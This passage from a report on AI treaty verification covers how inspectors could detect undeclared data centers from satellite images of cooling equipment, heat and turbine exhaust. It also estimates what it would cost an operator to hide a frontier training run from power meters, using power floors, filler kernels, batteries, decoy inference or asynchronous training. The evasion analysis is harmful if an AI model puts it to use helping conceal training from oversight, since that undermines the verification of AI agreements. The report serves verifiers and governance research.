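An undeclared site provides no power meter readings for comparison, so its cooling equipment may be the best physical evidence available from outside. Epoch AI identifies the type of equipment in satellite images, measures or counts the fans, and estimates how much heat each unit can remove. It then divides the total by an allowance for heat from sources other than the computers.

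At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow in a permit document implied almost exactly the same capacity. Epoch AI's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values available for comparison. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, though equipment specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two.

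The method can produce large errors if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 GW for one building. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

An estimate with an error of 40% is far too imprecise to reveal a hidden run inside a declared site. The images also show how much cooling an operator has installed, which may be more than it uses. But if an operator declared 50 MW and its building had cooling for 150 MW, the difference would be larger than the method's likely error, and an inspector should ask about it.

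Cooling equipment becomes less distinctive as sites shrink. *How to Catch a GPU* traces the change:

| Size in H100-class chips | Heat | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
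| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers beside a container | Like the air conditioning on 43% of US commercial buildings |

An automatic classifier cited in the paper found every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and none of this accounts for operators trying to hide. The paper does not rule out that actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go undetected.

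### Can satellites measure the heat itself?

A thermal satellite image can show whether equipment is running. The Landsat satellites record heat in squares 100 meters wide, so a building of 2,000 square meters would fill only a fifth of one square. Newer commercial satellites use squares 3.5 meters wide, and the same building would fill about 160 of them.

SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images, published one of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The image shows which rooftop chillers and transformers are active. SatVu does not estimate the site's power, which would be difficult to calculate from surface temperature alone because fans carry much of the heat away in moving air. The main weakness for an inspector is that a warm chiller looks the same whether the computers are mining bitcoin or training AI.

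These thermal images are more useful for monitoring known sites than for finding unknown ones. According to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), each image covers 16 square kilometers, so covering Texas once would take more than 43,000. The company also advertises monitoring in any weather, although clouds block infrared light.

An operator could try to hide the heat from satellites by putting the data center underwater. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered 100,000 H100-class chips on the seabed, which would give off 150 to 200 MW of heat. At a depth of about 35 meters, even a modest current would keep surface warming within 0.3°C, which is no more than natural variation. In a calm lake, the same data center could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C. They consider an underwater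 run unlikely because large runs need frequent repairs by hand and satellites can track the few ships able to lay the power cables.

### Exhaust from a private power plant

A site that generates its own power also emits turbine exhaust. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used this exhaust to monitor the gas plant that supplies xAI's Colossus 2 data center and sits about 1.5 kilometers from it. As of July 2026, the data center had roughly 770,000 GPUs and drew nearly 1 GW.

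The satellite instrument TEMPO measures air pollution over the United States every hour, in areas of about 2 by 4.5 kilometers. One reading is too noisy to isolate a power plant in a city, so the team averaged two weeks of readings at a time. The team also rotated the images to line up the wind, subtracted the pollution recorded before the turbines arrived, and corrected the result using measurements from instruments in the chimneys of seven power plants.

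The team first detected the plant's exhaust in December 2025. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per hour. An error of about a fifth is too large for energy accounting, and emissions per unit of energy depend heavily on the turbines' exhaust controls. An inspector could still use the method to detect a large power source that no utility meter records.

This method works only if the exhaust is dirty enough to detect. The plant's permit for 41 permanent turbines with modern controls implies emissions of about 47 kilograms per hour, which the team could not have detected. An operator hiding a private power plant could therefore remove this sign by installing the controls that clean-air rules already require.

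## What does it cost to flatten a hidden training run?

An operator can flatten its power draw by using extra electricity, giving up accelerator time, buying new equipment or accepting a longer run. We can compare these options using the 100 MW site with about 55,000 GB200 GPUs, supposing that it secretly trains one model for 90 days. Each second, the site draws 100 MW for the 0.7 seconds in which the chips compute and 70 MW for the 0.3 seconds in which they wait.

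### The electricity bill

A 90% power floor would lift the draw during each pause from 70 to 90 MW. The pauses take up 30% of the time, so the site's average draw would rise by 0.3 × 20 = 6 MW, from 91 to 97 MW, or 6.6%. Over 90 days, the extra 6 MW would add up to about 13,000 megawatt-hours.

*EasyRider*, a Stanford paper, assumes an electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which it describes as conservative. At that price, the floor adds $1.3 million to the run's $19.7 million electricity bill.

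Other assumptions change the result, but not by enough to matter much. *Lit Silicon* (2025), a paper on how uneven heat affects groups of GPUs, gives an average electricity price of 14 cents per kilowatt-hour as of August 2025. The heat from a power floor also needs cooling, which adds to the energy used. The paper reports that data centers use 1.56 times as much energy as their computing equipment on average, mostly because of cooling, while Google's use only 1.09 times as much.

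| Assumption | Extra electricity over 90 days |
|---|---|
| 90% floor, 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $1.3 million |
| The same at 14 cents | $1.8 million |
| 14 cents, with average overhead for cooling and other equipment added | $2.8 million |
| 10 cents, with the 10.5% overhead that Choukse and colleagues simulated | $2.1 million |
| 10 cents, with a draw that falls to 20 MW in each pause | $4.5 million |

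### The chips cost far more

Ardestani and colleagues call electricity costs secondary because data centers and accelerators cost far more than the power they use. The example supports this. *EasyRider* estimates that a GB200 rack costs $3.7 million. NVIDIA's standard rack holds 72 GPUs, so 55,000 GPUs fill about 764 racks, which cost $2.8 billion. Choukse and colleagues give five years as a GPU's typical life. If the cost is spread evenly over that period, 90 days of those racks cost $139 million.

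Racks and electricity cost about $1.77 million a day, excluding the building, so a one-day delay costs more than running the power floor for all 90 days.

For this reason, filler kernels cost more than the electricity they use. Filling every pause up to 100 MW would add $1.9 million to the electricity bill. Meta's filler slows training by less than 3%, which could lengthen the run by up to 2.8 days, at a cost of up to $4.9 million. Firefly's limit is a 5% slowdown, which could lengthen it by up to 4.7 days and cost up to $8.4 million. The total, including electricity, is therefore at most about $7 million for a filler like Meta's and $10 million for one like Firefly.

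A commercial operator would notice losses of that size. Ardestani and colleagues raised each GPU's power limit from 960 to 1,020 watts to gain 2% to 3% in performance, then built a system that adjusts the limits during operation to gain about 2% more. A company that works this hard for 2% is unlikely to run a filler without a good reason, though a government that wants a secret model may hardly care about the loss.

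An operator can also narrow the power swing by lowering the chips' power limit, which lowers the peaks. Meta's simulations before deployment predicted that cutting the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce each GPU's performance by 5%, and cutting it to 900 watts would reduce it by 12%. A 12% loss would add about 12 days to the run. But Meta chose a limit near 1,000 watts to fit more GPUs into the same power supply, so ordinary good management already produces part of this flattening.

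### Storage costs money at the start

The parts for *EasyRider*'s prototype cost $0.35 per watt. At that price, storage for all 100 MW would cost $35 million. If the equipment lasts as long as the chips, 90 days of use accounts for $1.7 million of that. Charging and discharging lose about 0.4 MW, which adds less than $0.1 million.

A battery and a power floor therefore cost about the same over the run, although the operator has to buy the battery in advance. But if constant cycling wore the battery out in a year, as can happen to small backup batteries, its cost over the run would rise to $8.6 million. The battery price is based on the parts list of a single 10 kW unit and leaves out installation and maintenance.

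On an old server with two GPUs, the same team measured 19% less energy use with its battery than with a filler program. That probably overstates the battery's advantage in a long training run, because the filler needed a warm-up of about 41 seconds, which matters a lot in a short test but hardly at all over 90 days.

Storage can also benefit an honest operator because, as Choukse and colleagues point out, it can lower a site's peak demand. In the example, the peak falls from 100 to 91 MW. If the grid connection limits the size of the site, the operator could in principle use the difference to run up to 10% more chips.

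### Making training look like serving

Flattening a training run's power draw does not make its chips' activity resemble inference. Scher and Thiergart illustrated how much imitating inference might slow training. Suppose training uses 40% of a chip's arithmetic capacity on average and inference uses 20%. An operator could slow training until its utilization matched that of inference. Each chip would then do half as much training per day, so the run would take twice as long or need twice as many chips.

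In the example, the run would last 180 days instead of 90. The extra rack time alone would cost $139 million, about a hundred times as much as the power floor. Alternatively, the operator could buy another $2.8 billion of racks. The operator would also lose about as much performance as a new generation of chips adds. Ardestani and colleagues projected that GB200 chips would deliver 1.9 times the total performance of H100s within the same 150 MW.

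Scher and Thiergart thought a state might accept this, because they assumed governments would be willing to spend heavily to break an agreement. Their lower estimate, a 20% slowdown, would cost $32 million in the example. Both figures are illustrative, but the assumed 20% utilization for serving is close to what Gao and colleagues measured.

The expense may matter even less to a state than these figures suggest. Once the state owns the chips, a day's delay costs about $0.2 million in electricity. The other $1.55 million is the value of what the chips could have done instead, which is a real loss if they would otherwise serve paying customers. A government that bought them only for this run mainly loses time.

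Halving utilization is less certain to work, so the state might double the length of its run and still be caught. Scher and Thiergart were unsure whether an operator could control a chip's behavior precisely enough. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier still caught 59% of the samples from a similar disguise. A synchronous run at half speed also has a rhythm that a building meter can record, unless the operator smooths it too.

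### Changing how the model trains

Asynchronous schedules may be the cheapest way to weaken the common rhythm, because they need no batteries and use no extra power. However, the model may learn less well. Scher and Thiergart review early tests of DiLoCo, in which a model with 150 million parameters learned about as well as with ordinary training when the groups merged every 500 steps. A model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse, even when the groups merged every 125 steps.

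Google's newer version closed most of that gap for models of up to 9 billion parameters. If this holds at frontier scale, an operator could save money by adopting it, because training runs that use it lose less time to hardware failures.

Mixing training with serving is a greater burden, mainly because it slows the run. The tracker that Kimpson and colleagues built detected every simulated run that shared a building with other training jobs, even when the run made up 20% of the AI load. A run confined to a fifth of the example's chips would take about 450 days, though the operator could earn money from the other four fifths.

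When Gargiulo and Kulp alternated real training steps with decoy inference, training throughput fell by 48% to 56%, which would stretch the 90-day run to between 173 and 205 days. Across all their disguises, the loss ranged from 28% to 69%. The operator could recover some of the cost by replacing the decoys with real user requests, but would then have to fit the training around user demand.

Varying the amount of work in each step took 93% to 267% more compute in the experiment by Kimpson and colleagues. At the example's scale, that would add 84 to 240 days and $148 million to $425 million in cost.

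Those percentages may be too high for a frontier model with noisier gradients. For the version with the higher percentage, the formula that Kimpson and colleagues use predicts 184% when the gradient noise scale equals 8 of the small batches that make up a step, but only 53% when it equals 128. Their small model had a noise scale of about 14.

### One account for the 90-day run

| Measure | Extra days | Extra cost | Basis for the underlying figures |
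|---|---|---|---|
| Power floor at 90% | About 0 | $1.3 million | Calculation; no published test on a real training job |
| Filler kernel | Up to 2.8 or 4.7 | Up to $7 million or $10 million | Slowdowns measured by Ardestani and colleagues and by Choukse and colleagues |
| Storage in the racks | 0 | $1.8 million | Parts for one 10 kW prototype |
| Asynchronous training | About 0 | Possibly none | Models of up to 9 billion parameters |
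| Decoy inference | 83 to 115 | $147 million to $204 million | One H200 chip, four models |
| Varied work per step | 84 to 240 | $148 million to $425 million | One A100 chip, a model with 30 million parameters |
| Halved utilization | 90 | At least $139 million | Illustration by Scher and Thiergart |

The costs in the table are estimates for this example, scaled up from the listed sources. They show how much the measures differ in cost, but they could be wrong by a large factor for any particular run. The estimates for decoy inference and varied work are the least certain, because nobody has tried either on a large cluster.

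More expensive measures are not always more effective. For example, Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still detected nearly all the runs with decoys after it was trained on other disguises.

### Does a slower run escape inspection?

Training on fewer chips for longer does little to hide a run from inspectors who sample chips at random and check them for saved copies of model weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit's proposal for monitoring large training runs, examines this case. If the operator uses half as many chips, each sample is half as likely to hit one of them. But the run lasts twice as long, so the inspectors take twice as many samples, and the two effects nearly cancel.

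Suppose a run occupies 20% of all the chips, and the samples taken during the run have a 90% chance of catching it. If the run instead used half as many chips for twice as long, the chance would still be about 89%.

Most disguises in the table are worse for the operator because they use all the same chips less efficiently. If a run takes twice as long on the same number of chips, its chance of escaping detection falls from 10% to 1%. This assumes that every sample is an independent chance to catch the run. The simulated runs with varied work that never set off the alarm show that this is not always true of power readings.

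A longer run also means more hardware failures, more employees who know about the project, and more time for competitors to catch up. If an agreement tracked chip sales, the operator could not easily avoid these problems by buying more chips to finish sooner.

### Which costs would the operator pay anyway?

Only the costs that hiding adds to the operator's bill can deter it from hiding a run. The cost of smoothing power for the grid is mostly not one of them, because a hidden 100 MW run puts the same strain on turbines and transformers as a declared one, and its operator may face the same connection rules. If the operator has already bought a battery, it has spent that money whether or not it cheats. The electricity for a power floor is a running cost, but an honest developer training the same model would pay it too.

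Suppose the utility allows swings of 10 MW, and the operator meets that limit with a 90% floor. To fill the remaining dip in power during each pause, the operator would need another 3 MW on average, or $0.65 million of electricity over 90 days. It would also need a filler kernel, because NVIDIA's controls don't allow a floor above 90%. The slowdown could take a few more days. These costs are small compared with the $159 million of racks and electricity that the run uses.

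An operator that built a site for serving users and never needed much smoothing may have to spend up to $35 million on energy storage to hide a large synchronous run there. This is still little compared with the price of the chips, but the purchase leaves invoices and equipment that an inspector can ask about.

A verifier can make concealment more expensive by choosing where to measure. A battery installed for the grid may hide the rhythm from a grid-side meter at no extra cost. If the meter is between the battery and the chips, the operator may have to vary the work in each step. That would cost at least $148 million if the small-model result carries over.

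This deterrent would fail if a cheaper measure also worked against meters near the chips. Filler work is the main candidate, because no published power record of a large run shows how much it hides. If filler work can hide the training rhythm from a fast meter in practice, evading that meter would cost at most $10 million instead of at least $148 million. Asynchronous training could lower the cost further at the building level, possibly to nothing.
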